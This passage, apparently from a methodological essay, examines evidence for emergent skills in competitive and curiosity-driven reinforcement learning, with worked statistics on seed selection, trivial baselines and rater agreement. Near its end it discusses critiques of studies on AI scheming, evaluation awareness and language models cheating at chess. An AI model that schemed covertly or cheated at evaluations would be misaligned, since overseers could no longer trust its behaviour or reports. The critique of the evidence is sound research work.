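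Critics reply that some jumps remain with other metrics. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cites tasks such as modular arithmetic. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence. If four models of increasing size scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their emergence score would be 8.5 (the total rise of 85 points divided by the median step of 10). That is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is 70 points.

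In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints of three models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed around 25%, the level of guessing, until the pre-training loss (the model's average error in predicting its training text) fell to about 2.2. The probability the models gave the correct answer also began to improve at about that point, although this measure is continuous.

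Du and colleagues also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold as well, but they warn that this doesn't always mean better performance. For example, a model that guesses by putting all its confidence in a random option has an expected score of 1.5, while one that guesses by giving each option 25% scores 0.75.

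These results are good evidence that improvement on a task can start late, but weaker evidence of a jump, because performance climbed gradually after the threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point in training. Exact-match scoring can't explain that. However, such measures are related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent results would be.

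Partial credit may also measure the wrong thing. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute depends partly on what a metric means for mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. This matters in a contest because the opponent responds to results. If Control gets nine out of ten steps right but fails to shut the door, Explore can walk out. When Control's success rate rises from 3% to 35%, Explore's situation changes quickly, even if Control's policy has changed gradually. To explain a contest, researchers therefore need to measure both accuracy on each step, to follow the policy, and completed behaviours, to follow the pressure on the opponent.

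### Runs that fall into two groups

Differences between random seeds could also explain sudden jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different seed. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that performed well on the longer numbers and one that performed badly.

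As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose more gradually, except for an abrupt change between two and three layers. The runs still split into failures and successes when the researchers used a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any token in the correct answer, so exact-match scoring did not cause the split.

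Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a similar split in a larger model. They reset part of it at random, with 80 different seeds, and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some runs ended with accuracy near 0% because the model didn't answer in the required format, while others reached 25% or more.

A graph with one run at each size can therefore be misleading. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next. If researchers train one model of each size, this increase in probability could produce any of four graphs. There is a 42% chance that only the larger model succeeds, which would look like a sudden breakthrough, a 28% chance that both fail, an 18% chance that both succeed, and a 12% chance that only the smaller one succeeds.

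These experiments varied model size and training data rather than training time, but contests between policies could have the same problem. Selecting the best runs makes it worse. If half of all runs never learn a behaviour, the best three of six will all have learned it about 66% of the time.

### Phases without an opponent

Ordered phases with rapid transitions can also appear without an opponent. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese on an 11-by-11 grid and rewarded it more for getting there sooner. The cheese was in the top-left corner in some episodes and in a random place in the others.

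In the run that Elliott and colleagues plot, the mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top-left corner but went through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Performance was roughly level during each phase and improved rapidly between phases. The researchers calculated performance exactly from all 14,520 possible positions of mouse and cheese, so sampling noise can't explain the jumps.

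They dated the phases by comparing the mouse's action probabilities with those of an ideal policy for each phase, and report that the dates changed little across a range of thresholds. They did this for 12 versions of the task, with 14 or 15 seeds each. Two versions never showed the middle phase, and some runs of a third version skipped it. The run in their main graph comes from a version they chose for further study because it most often produced two transitions.

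Elliott and colleagues explain the phases with a theory of an idealised learner that weighs performance against complexity. Leaving out smaller terms, the learner prefers the policy with the lowest value of

$$F = nG + \lambda \log n$$

Here *n* is the number of episodes seen so far, and *G* is the policy's regret, the gap between its average reward and the best possible. The complexity λ measures roughly how precisely training must tune the network to produce the policy.

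Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.2 and a complexity of 30, while a better one has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 130. After 1,000 episodes, *F* is about 407 for the simple policy and 998 for the better one, so the odds strongly favour the simple one. The two values become equal at about 9,100 episodes. The odds depend exponentially on the difference in *F*, so in the 200 episodes around that point they go from about 7,000 to 1 in favour of the simple policy to about 7,000 to 1 against it.

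The learner therefore switches suddenly even though it gains experience at a constant rate. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out exactly how this ideal relates to ordinary training. Their experiment still shows that phases and rapid transitions can occur on a fixed task, so their appearance is not evidence that competition produced them.

### Testing whether one behaviour causes the next

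Ramp use caused ramp defence if the hiders would not have learned to lock the ramps had the seekers never used them. Researchers could test this in three ways.

Researchers could test whether one team's new skill causes the other team's response by freezing one team's learning. Suppose the seekers stop learning just before they discover ramp use. If the hiders still learn to lock the ramps in the usual time, ramp use was not the cause. In the standard version of hide-and-seek, a single network controls both teams, so the seekers would need their own frozen copy. If the hiders don't learn ramp defence, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have found a trick that works only against the frozen seekers and leaves them little reason to learn anything else.

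Researchers could also remove what a stage depends on. For example, they could leave the ramps in the game but prevent the seekers from grabbing them. The hiders could then still learn to lock the ramps, but would have no reason to. Taking the ramps out would be a poor test because it would make locking them impossible.

Finally, one side could start from a later checkpoint than the other. In the original training, hiders learned to lock the ramps about 85 million episodes after they learned to build shelters, but only about 10 million after seekers learned to use ramps. If the hiders had lacked only a reason to lock the ramps, hiders that have just learned to build shelters should learn to do so within about 10 million episodes of facing seekers that already use ramps.

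Neither Baker and colleagues nor Fickinger and colleagues report freezing one side partway through training. In the nearest published experiments, Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared a learning Alice with a random one, and Dennis and colleagues compared a learning adversary with randomly placed obstacles. In both cases, only the learning opponent produced a progression. These results support the idea of an autocurriculum in those games, but don't show that any particular stage caused the next.

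In their experiments, Baker and colleagues mostly changed the world or the learning method. One experiment suggests that pressure from an opponent is not always enough to produce a new skill. During training, a second network estimates how much reward the agents can still expect. It normally receives information about the whole playground, including what is hidden from the agents. When the researchers limited it to what the agents could see, training with the same amount of computing never got past the stage where the seekers use ramps and the hiders have not learned to defend against them.

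In another version, hiders could earn extra reward by eating food while they were hidden. The hiders ate less as the seekers got better at chasing, then more after learning to build forts. The amount they ate levelled off when the seekers learned to use ramps and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against them. This is good evidence that each side's new strategies affected the other's rewards, which the causal explanation requires. It doesn't show what either side would have learned without that effect.

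Baker and colleagues also removed the opponents and rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar states. These agents moved the boxes much less when novelty depended on everything they observed than when it depended only on where the boxes were. Because this experiment changed the reward as well as removing the opponents, comparing it with hide-and-seek can't isolate the effect of competition.

### The two transitions in the door world

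Fickinger and colleagues write that two "relatively short phase transitions" separate the three phases in the door world, and they call this "evidence of an emergent curriculum". Their graph shows two behaviours over training, going to the dark room and locking the agent in. They don't state how many runs the graph includes, and a reader can't infer the number from the rest of the paper. They describe comparing the best three of six seeds, but mention five in the caption for their Atari results.

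The order of the two behaviours is weak evidence of a curriculum, since it follows from how they are defined. The short transitions are hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. If the graph shows an average over several runs, they must have changed at about the same time, which would be impressive. If it shows one run, others may have changed slowly or not at all.

Locking the door also requires a long sequence of actions, and a picture beside the graph includes a key for locking it, which would add steps. The success rate for the whole sequence could rise quickly even if the success rate for each step rose slowly.

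At most one of the transitions is evidence about competition, because a lone surprise minimiser can also learn to go to the dark room. The argument for the other transition depends on Explore having learned, between the two, to move far away from the door. Fickinger and colleagues describe this in the text, but the graph shows only two other behaviours. It would help to plot how far the agent is from the door at the end of Explore's turn. If locking became common before that distance increased, their explanation would be wrong.

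If the distance increased first, researchers would still need to freeze Explore to establish the cause. They could save both policies after Control has learned to reach the dark room but before Explore has learned to leave it. They could then continue ten runs from that point with Explore learning and ten with Explore frozen. Suppose Control learned to lock the door in nine of the runs with Explore learning and one of the runs with Explore frozen. If freezing made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 1,000 such experiments.

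## Identifying skills by watching benchmark games

In a grid world, a simple program can check whether the agent has shut a door. Skills in video games are often harder to define precisely, so researchers usually look for them by watching. They train an agent without using the game's score, record it playing, and name the skills they see. Then they cite the score as evidence that the agent has learned those skills.

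Recordings and scores can both mislead. A recording shows that a behaviour occurred but not how often it occurs, and an agent can sometimes score well without having the skill that observers attribute to it.

### Atari and Doom

Many of these games come from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented software that lets a program play Atari games, and they tested several learning methods on 55 of them. The program receives the screen image and chooses joystick movements and button presses. Researchers can also read the console's memory, which holds the complete state of the game, including where everything is, in only 128 bytes.

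ViZDoom is similar software for Doom, a 1993 game in which the player sees through the character's eyes and shoots monsters. According to *ViZDoom Competitions* (2018), ViZDoom's developers wanted a game that could run hundreds or thousands of times faster than real time, wait for the agent's decisions and support custom scenarios. They considered six game engines, including those of Quake III and Half-Life 2, before choosing Doom.

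These platforms give researchers a shared set of games with ready-made scores. But game designers usually write scores to reward survival and progress, which Fickinger and colleagues give as a reason to expect Adversarial Surprise to do well. Making progress tends to reveal more of the game, which suits Explore, while dying abruptly returns the player to the start, which Control should learn to avoid. If the method works, it should therefore score highly, but a much simpler policy might too.

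### The Adversarial Surprise results

Fickinger and colleagues tested their method in four Atari games and one Doom scenario. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Berzerk, the player walks through mazes and shoots robots. In Assault and Space Invaders, the player controls a gun at the bottom of the screen, with enemies above. In Take Cover, the Doom scenario, monsters throw fireballs from the far side of a room.

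The Explore policy acted for 64 steps at a time and the Control policy for 128. The baselines were random network distillation, asymmetric self-play, SMiRL and Adversarially Guided Actor-Critic (AGAC), in which a second policy predicts the agent's actions and the agent is trained to be hard to predict. None of the methods used the game score in training. Fickinger and colleagues call the evaluation "zero-shot transfer", although the agents played the same games they had trained on and only the measure of success was new.

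Adversarial Surprise scored highest in Berzerk, Assault, Space Invaders and Take Cover, while SMiRL scored highest in Freeway. Fickinger and colleagues plot the scores without listing them, which makes it hard to compare them with results from elsewhere. They explain the rivals' weaknesses as follows:

- Random network distillation often got worse over time, because its reward shrinks as the game becomes familiar.
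- SMiRL avoided surprise by hiding from enemies.
- In asymmetric self-play, Alice could quickly reach states that Bob could not copy.
- In AGAC, the second policy could not predict the agent's actions well when the screen was noisy.

In the videos, Fickinger and colleagues identify three kinds of skill: hiding from enemies behind walls or barriers, shooting enemies in Doom and the three Atari shooting games, and hopping across the road in Freeway. They don't report how often the agents did any of these things.

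The training used some information about success. In both Atari and Doom, the program emptied the buffer whenever the agent lost a life. A new density model may predict the first few screens badly, and Control would then receive a penalty after each death. That could teach the agent to stay alive, even though neither policy received the score. Burda and colleagues avoided this kind of hint in their curiosity study by not telling the agents when a game had ended.

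### Choosing the best three of six runs

Fickinger and colleagues compare the best three of six runs for each method and call this a measure of best-case performance. That is legitimate to measure, but selecting the best runs can change which method ranks first.

Suppose the scores of different runs follow a normal distribution. Out of six runs, the best will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the true mean, the second best 0.64 above and the third 0.20 above, so the best three average about 0.70 above. Selecting the best three therefore raises the average score more for methods whose results vary more between runs.

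| Method | True mean | Standard deviation | Expected mean of the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 107 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 128 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 118 |

A and B are equally good on average, but B appears 21 points better. C is 10 points worse than A but appears 11 points better. The error bars also shrink, because the best three runs are typically only about two-thirds as spread out as runs in general.

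If adversarial training is as unstable as its critics say, Adversarial Surprise may have gained more from this selection than the other methods did. But Fickinger and colleagues don't report how widely the six runs varied, and another method could have gained more in some games. A graph of all six runs for each method would show how much each one gained.

The selection also weakens the claim that the skills emerged without the score. The researchers probably picked the best runs by game score. If so, they used the score to choose which agents to report, though not to train them.

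### How well can an agent play without looking?

We next check how much an agent can score without any skill. Bellemare and colleagues included three trivial policies in their study. One chose actions at random, one repeated a single action for the whole game, and one mostly repeated a single action but occasionally chose another at random. The table shows the policies' scores in the four games that Fickinger and colleagues used, along with the best result from five learning methods that trained on the score.

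| Game | Random actions | Best single action | Mostly one action | Best learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
| Berzerk | 233.8 | 670.0 | 552.9 | 501.3 |
| Assault | 334.3 | 357.0 | 497.8 | 628.0 |
| Space Invaders | 156.1 | 245.0 | 270.5 | 250.1 |

In three of the four games, a policy that repeated one action regardless of what was on the screen beat every learning method. Those methods were primitive by today's standards, and the repeated action was chosen after seeing which one scored best. Even so, an agent that scores 500 in Berzerk does far better than random play but worse than a policy that always takes the same action.

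Fickinger and colleagues compared their method only with other learning methods, not with random play or a fixed action. Their scores may well be far above those in the table, but the table can't simply serve as the missing baseline because game settings can differ between studies. Bellemare and colleagues, for example, stopped every game after 18,000 frames (five minutes of play). A new study should run trivial policies under the same settings as its agents.

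### Crossing the road

The problem is clearest in Freeway. The game has only three actions (do nothing, move up and move down), as *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, and the player scores only when the chicken gets across the road. The single action that scored 21 must therefore be "up". *DyMoDreamer* (2025) gives the average human score as 30, so a policy that always moves up and ignores the cars scores about 70% as much as the average person.

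Random play scores nothing in Freeway because the chicken keeps moving back down and the cars push it back too. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), a random policy will almost certainly never score within 100,000 frames, and the solution is to have the agent choose "up" much more often for a while. The paper's method normally picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, but for Freeway the paper changes a setting so that the agent nearly always picks the most probable action. *DyMoDreamer* does the same. Of the six learning methods in its Freeway results, four scored 0, one scored 6.4 and one scored 33.

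Bellemare and colleagues also tested a planner that simulated the results of different sequences of moves. It scored 290,700 in Asterix, where always taking the best single action scored 650, but only 0.4 in Freeway. The planner looked at most 300 frames (five seconds) ahead, and random moves probably never got the chicken across in that time. A Freeway score therefore depends far more on whether the agent keeps moving up than on how cleverly it otherwise plays.

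"Hopping across the road" is therefore a weak claim, because it may describe the video accurately but also describes a policy that always moves up. To show that an agent avoids traffic, researchers could count how many times cars hit the chicken per crossing and compare the result with that of the always-up policy. They could also use the game's second mode, which has heavier, faster traffic and includes trucks. An agent that watches the cars should lose fewer points there than one that doesn't.

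A network can also come to prefer one action by accident. If a useless training method made each run settle on one of the three actions at random, one run in three would settle on "up" and score 21. The others would score 0, so the true average would be 7, but the best three of six runs would average about 13. Nothing suggests that this happened with Adversarial Surprise, but the example shows how selecting runs and leaving out trivial policies can together make a useless method look fairly good.

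### Why did SMiRL do well in Freeway?

Fickinger and colleagues say SMiRL succeeds in Freeway because low surprise there corresponds closely to staying alive and not being hit by cars. They also list Freeway among the games where seeking novelty can kill the agent. But the cars don't kill the chicken; *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes them as setting it back some way down the road. The surest way to avoid being hit is to stay at the bottom, which scores nothing.

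Later results do not support the explanation either. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise minimiser on Atari Freeway, and it scored zero. Their surprise-seeking agent did fairly well, and their adaptive agent did slightly better. They averaged five seeds and used a different learning algorithm from Fickinger and colleagues, and either difference might explain the conflicting results. The earlier SMiRL agents may have drifted into moving up, but checking this would require looking at their actions.

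Results for novelty-seeking agents are inconsistent too. In Freeway, the agent in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* stood and watched the traffic, because the moving cars kept producing new combinations of features. It learned to cross only after the researchers reduced the novelty bonus so that the game's own reward mattered more. Whether an agent seeks or avoids surprise therefore doesn't reliably predict its Freeway score, and the score is poor evidence of which approach teaches useful skills.

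### Shooting and hiding

In the other three Atari games, an agent can hit enemies without aiming. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) warns that a score doesn't make clear what a policy is doing, and gives examples. In Seaquest, agents trained with a method called SARSA usually held down the fire button and alternated between moving down-left and down-right. In Gopher, another agent moved to a fixed spot and fired repeatedly. In Krull, jumping over and over earned a very high score.

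Somebody watching the Seaquest agent could truthfully report that it shoots enemies. If that is meant to imply that the agent aims, researchers should compare its hit rate with that of a policy that fires just as often but ignores the screen. One such policy replays the agent's actions from one game in another where the enemies are in different positions. If 30% of the agent's shots hit, a replay hit rate of 28% would mean that the agent hardly aims, while a rate of 10% would mean that it responds to where the enemies are.

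The claim about Doom has a more basic problem, which is that the agent may not have been able to shoot. Fickinger and colleagues say they used Take Cover, where the player can only move left and right by default, according to a copy of ViZDoom's scenario notes hosted by Code Climate. The notes describe a rectangular room with monsters along the opposite wall, and more monsters appear over time. The player gets one point for each tic, the game's smallest unit of time, until it dies. They may have added a fire button, but the paper doesn't mention one.

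The score in Take Cover measures only survival, so it would not be evidence of shooting even if the agent had a gun. A high score is much better evidence of aim in one scenario from the Farama Foundation's *Default scenarios/environments*, where the player gets 106 points for killing the right monster, loses 44 for killing the wrong one, and loses 5 for every shot and 1 for every tic. An agent that kills the right monster with one shot after 20 tics scores 81, while one that needs ten shots in the same time scores 36.

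An agent could survive in Take Cover by dodging fireballs, or by constantly running from side to side, which would also make it hard to hit. Fickinger and colleagues describe the agent as moving while avoiding enemy fire. They found that, in the first 1,000 training steps, Adversarial Surprise visited every position along the room's width, while random network distillation missed both edges and SMiRL missed one. But an agent could achieve the same coverage by running all the way left and then all the way right. A test of dodging could compare how the agent moves when a fireball is coming towards it with how it moves when the fireball will miss.

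### When the score misses the behaviour

A striking behaviour may also not show up in the score. When Burda and colleagues rewarded both paddles in Pong for surprise, they saw long rallies. Nobody scores during a rally, so an observer who had only the points would see two players achieving very little. Rally length is easy to measure, though, and a program can count hits without interpretation.

Even a score with a clear meaning may be weak evidence of skill. In the small version of the butterfly world, Hugessen and colleagues found that the surprise minimiser and an agent acting at random both caught most of the butterflies. Catching them was evidence of learning only on the larger map, where random agents caught few. The researchers included a random agent in every comparison, which made this easy to see.

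In Tetris, their surprise minimiser consistently survived for the full 200 steps. It learned faster or better from low surprise than another agent did from the game's own reward, which in this version was only a penalty for losing. This supports the original claim about SMiRL more strongly than a good score in Freeway would, because to survive in Tetris the agent has to keep clearing rows by fitting the pieces together.

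### Kiting and focus fire

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) also identified skills by watching. Their agents controlled soldiers in a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft, and the learning signal came from reaching a goal, which was to reduce the enemies' total health to zero. This was not adversarial training in the sense used here, because the signal did not come from a contest between two learners.

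The agents learned from failures by treating whatever they had achieved as if it had been the goal. For instance, if a fight ended with the enemies' total health at 60, the agents could learn how to reduce it to 60. This helps explain how they could improve before winning a single fight. Agents trained with a rival method that rewarded only winning continued to act more or less at random.

In a scenario where each side has two long-range and three short-range fighters, Nimonkar and colleagues describe these stages:

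| Training steps | What they saw |
|---|---|
| At first | Agents fled, ran into the boundary and died |
| Later | Agents stood still and shot approaching enemies |
| By 2 million | Agents had tried various strategies, without yet winning |
| 4 million | "Kiting" and focus fire |
| 8 million | Agents moved as a group and different types of fighter behaved differently |
| End of training | Agents moved in step and all attacked the same target |

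Kiting means attacking an enemy while backing away to stay out of its reach, and focus fire means that several fighters attack the same enemy. Nimonkar and colleagues report no wins by 2 million steps but don't say when the first one came. By 5 million steps, the method was winning 60% of fights in a closely related version of the scenario, so some wins might have come before the skills they name at 4 million.

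The evidence that the method works is much stronger than the evidence for particular skills. Nimonkar and colleagues ran five seeds per method and estimated an average 94% chance that theirs would do better than one of the standard alternatives. For the skills, they mainly describe what the agents did at several points in training.

Focus fire can be hard to identify because it becomes more likely by chance as enemies die. If five fighters each choose one of five enemies at random, all five will choose the same one in only 0.16% of cases. With two enemies left, this rises to 6.25%, and with one it is 100%. Agents that kill more enemies will spend more of each fight in these later stages, so they will appear to focus their fire more even if they choose targets at random. Fighters that always attack the nearest enemy will also often share a target.

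A fair count would compare the agents' targeting with random and nearest-enemy targeting when the same number of enemies are alive in the same positions. Kiting also needs a clear definition. It could require a fighter to attack, move away from an enemy that is about to reach it, and attack again, at least twice in a row. Otherwise, an agent that happens to shoot while running away, as these agents did early on, might count as kiting.

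### A better way to watch

Watching games is still useful, particularly for finding behaviours that nobody expected. Problems arise when researchers use the same recordings both to discover a behaviour and to show that it is common. If they watch 1,000 games and publish the ten most interesting clips, all ten could show a behaviour that occurs in only 1% of games.

A sound procedure would separate finding behaviours from counting them. Researchers could first watch as many recordings as they like and write a codebook with a definition of each behaviour and rules for difficult cases. For "hiding" in Space Invaders, the codebook might require the player's gun to move under a barrier while an enemy shot is falling towards it and stay there until the shot has gone. A gun that was already under the barrier would not count. This definition leaves open whether the agent is hiding on purpose.

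Next, the researchers would draw new clips at random from every seed, including the bad ones, and from several points in training. At least two raters would code each clip without knowing which method produced it or how long the agent had trained. The set should include clips of random play and of fixed actions. If raters report "shooting enemies" as often for a policy that only holds down the fire button as for the trained agent, that label doesn't identify a skill that training produced.

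Raters should work separately, so that their agreement reveals whether the codebook is clear. Suppose two raters code 100 clips for hiding, with these results:

| | Second rater: hiding | Second rater: not hiding |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: hiding | 40 | 15 |
| First rater: not hiding | 15 | 30 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 clips, which sounds quite good. But each rater chose "hiding" for 55% of the clips, so two people who made that choice at random would often agree as well. Both would choose "hiding" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of cases and "not hiding" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 20.25%, so they would agree 50.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

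$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.70-0.505}{1-0.505}\approx 0.39$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so these raters achieved only about 39% of the possible improvement over chance. Because the sample is small, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The researchers should rewrite the definition and test it on new clips before using it to compare methods.

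Raw agreement is even less informative when a behaviour is rare, as it often is early in training. If two raters watch 100 clips, both might see hiding in 2, neither in 90, and each alone in 4. They then agree on 92% of the clips, but they would agree on nearly 89% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.29. They agree on only 2 of the 10 clips in which at least one of them saw hiding.

Rater errors can also change when a skill seems to appear. Suppose a rater wrongly sees hiding in 15% of clips that don't contain it. A checkpoint that never hides would have a measured hiding rate of 15%. If researchers set the onset threshold at 10%, they would report that the behaviour had begun before it existed. They can detect this problem by giving the rater clips from an untrained policy, in which the rater should see hardly any hiding.

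For some behaviours, researchers don't need raters. An Atari game's memory contains the positions of its objects, so a program could count the cars that hit the chicken or check whether the gun is under a barrier. Writing the program takes some work for each game, but the program applies the same definition to every frame and can process millions of them. People would still have to watch a sample to check that the definition matches the behaviour they meant.

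Vision-language models, which can answer questions about images or video, can also code more clips than people could watch. Rho and colleagues used one to caption clips of their robots' skills. Before relying on a model as a rater, researchers should have people code a random sample of the same clips and calculate kappa between the people and the model. They should do this for each behaviour, because a model that can recognise a chicken crossing a road may be much worse at recognising kiting. Asking the same model twice is not a substitute, since it could make the same mistake both times.

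## From behaviour to purpose: the inference and its premises

A codebook can define hiding in Space Invaders without settling whether the agent hides on purpose. Readers of a paper seldom get such a definition and instead read that "the agent learned to hide", which can mean at least five things, ranging from a weak claim to a very strong one.

| Claim | Applied to a hider | Evidence against it |
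|---|---|---|
| It happens | In some recording, the hider ends up behind a wall, out of sight | No recording shows it |
| It is regular | The hider gets out of sight in most episodes | It is rare in a random sample of episodes |
| It pays | Getting out of sight brings more reward than staying in view | Hiders score just as well when researchers prevent it |
| It is flexible | With one hiding place blocked, the same hider finds another | The hider keeps running at the blocked one |
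| It is a general competence | The hider can work out what others see, and uses this outside hide-and-seek | The hider fails at other tasks that depend on what others see |

A stronger claim doesn't always include the weaker ones. A hider might regularly turn in a circle on the way to shelter because nothing in the reward discourages it, even though turning doesn't increase its reward. A rare behaviour can increase reward a lot when it occurs. A hider that uses three hiding places may have learned a separate habit for each, so a test of flexibility needs a situation that training did not include.

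A rich reading attributes a behaviour to a human-like competence, while a lean reading attributes it to the simplest process that would produce it. Most disputes are about whether the evidence for the first three claims also supports the last two.

### The wording in the papers

According to Baker and colleagues, the hiders in their game learn to "intentionally modify their environment". The counts of moved and locked boxes show that the hiders regularly modified it. In the version with food, hiders ate more once they could build forts, which suggests that the modifications helped them. "Intentionally" suggests at least flexibility, and there is some evidence of that too, because the walls and rooms changed from game to game and one policy had to build shelters in all of them.

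A separate set of hiders, trained in a version of the game where they could not lock the ramp, pulled it into their room instead. Training produced another way to keep the seekers out, but no single policy had to switch from one method to the other.

Baker and colleagues also claim that competition leads to "human-relevant skills", which is closer to the top of the scale. Their evidence for a general competence is mixed. When agents had to build a shelter around a cylinder, those that had played hide-and-seek learned slightly more slowly than those that started from scratch. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned the relevant skills, but that these were too entangled with one another to reuse.

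*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) lists "fooling opponents" among the skills of its simulated wrestlers and footballers. In a penalty shootout, the kicker moved quickly left and right once it was close to the ball. In one sumo run, a wrestler at the edge of the ring stepped aside when its opponent charged. Bansal and colleagues describe these movements from recordings without counting them, and note that different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour. This evidence supports little more than the claim that the behaviour happens.

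"Fooling" could also mean that the feint makes the goalkeeper move the wrong way, so the kicker scores more often. This is plausible, since the goalkeeper had learned to respond to the kicker's movements. In the strongest sense, "fooling" would mean that the kicker is trying to make the goalkeeper expect something false. Bansal and colleagues don't claim this, and they name reasoning about other agents as something future work might add.

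Fickinger and colleagues write that locking the door is "reminiscent of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde", the respectable doctor and his violent second self in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. The comparison fits the design, in which two policies take turns in one body. Applied to the locked door, it also suggests that Control knows about Explore and wants to restrain it, but their graph shows only how the behaviour developed over training.

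### From resemblance to competence

The step from a recording to a human-like competence usually goes unstated. For hiding, it would run like this:

1. The agent's behaviour resembles hiding.
2. When people hide, they do so because they understand what others can see.
3. Similar behaviour has similar causes.
4. Therefore the agent understands what others can see.

The first premise depends heavily on the observer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) describes a classic film by Heider and Simmel in which viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. If plain shapes can give that impression, a simulated body with arms and legs will do so more easily.

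Designers can also build a resemblance to human behaviour into the rewards. Bansal and colleagues gave their goalkeeper an extra 500 points for a save in which it touched the ball and another 500 if it was still standing at the end. They kept these rewards because they made the defending look more realistic. A goalkeeper that looks human after training with these rewards is weaker evidence of human-like competence than one that came to look human without them.

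The second premise assumes that we know why people do what they do. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, point out that researchers still disagree about what underlies abilities such as perception and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, to others), even in human adults. People also hide without working out what anyone can see, as when somebody ducks behind a car at a loud bang.

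The third premise is the weakest, because quite different processes can produce the same behaviour. A common test of theory of mind is whether the subject can predict what somebody with a false belief will do. For example, a character sees food put into one box and leaves, and someone then moves the food to another box. A subject who understands the character's mistake will expect the character to look in the first box, but so will a subject who follows the rule that others go to the box where the food was put while they were present, which doesn't involve beliefs.

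Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a program called ToMnet to predict the movements of agents in a simple grid world, and it passed a false-belief test. Shevlin and Halina write that psychologists would call this behaviour reading, meaning that the program predicts what others do without attributing mental states to them. They consider the result important partly because psychologists had suspected that behaviour reading could pass such tests but had not been able to demonstrate it in animals, whose full learning history they never know.

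The hiders' learning history is another reason to doubt the third premise. They needed about 25 million episodes before they built shelters, far more games than any child plays. They also had no human examples to copy, which rules out imitation as an explanation but also removes one route for human ways of thinking to enter the policy.

A behaviour is evidence of understanding only to the extent that it is more likely with understanding than without it. Training rewards hiders for getting out of sight however they manage it, so we would expect a trained hider to hide whether or not it understands what others see. The argument from hiding to understanding is therefore poor, though its conclusion could still be true.

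### Apes and signs

Researchers have made this kind of inference before, with poor results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares recent claims about AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her teachers took such combinations as evidence that she could compose new expressions. But she might have been signing "water" and then "bird" for two separate things, and we can't tell which from a single striking case.

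The psychologist Herbert Terrace began as an enthusiast. He recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, then analysed the signs statistically. The recordings showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest quoted "sentence" had 16 signs and repeatedly requested an orange, with no grammatical structure. The lean explanation was that Nim produced signs more or less at random until a treat arrived. Terrace reached this explanation by examining complete records rather than by assuming from the start that apes can't have language.

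Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in studies of AI "scheming", by which they mean the covert, strategic pursuit of unintended goals. They say these studies rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, lack a clear theory of what would count as evidence, and attribute beliefs and intentions without good grounds. They don't argue that scheming is impossible, and say they want stronger methods because the risks may be serious.

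One of their examples closely resembles the kicker's feint. In a study of language models playing chess against a strong program, the definition of cheating included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues object that an unexpected move may just be a bad one. Similarly, the kicker may have stepped left and right as a feint or to correct its position before the shot.

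In another example, researchers used the term "evaluation awareness" for models' ability to tell whether a transcript comes from a test. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. Likewise, in the door world, Control's ability to distinguish a noisy picture from a quiet one isn't evidence that it knows it is in danger of being taken back to the noise.

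Someone concerned about safety could reply that one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Freire and colleagues describe a similar argument about evolution, in which mistaking a predator for a bush is much worse than mistaking a bush for a predator. This difference is a good reason to take precautions before the evidence is complete, and researchers can do so while still describing what they suspect as a suspicion.

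### The case for lean readings

A program's name can lead people to assume it has a purpose before anyone has collected evidence. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) made fun of this habit among his fellow AI researchers and called such names "wishful mnemonics". Paine (2009), in a review with the same title, explains that these are labels such as "understand" that describe what programmers would like code to do rather than what it does.

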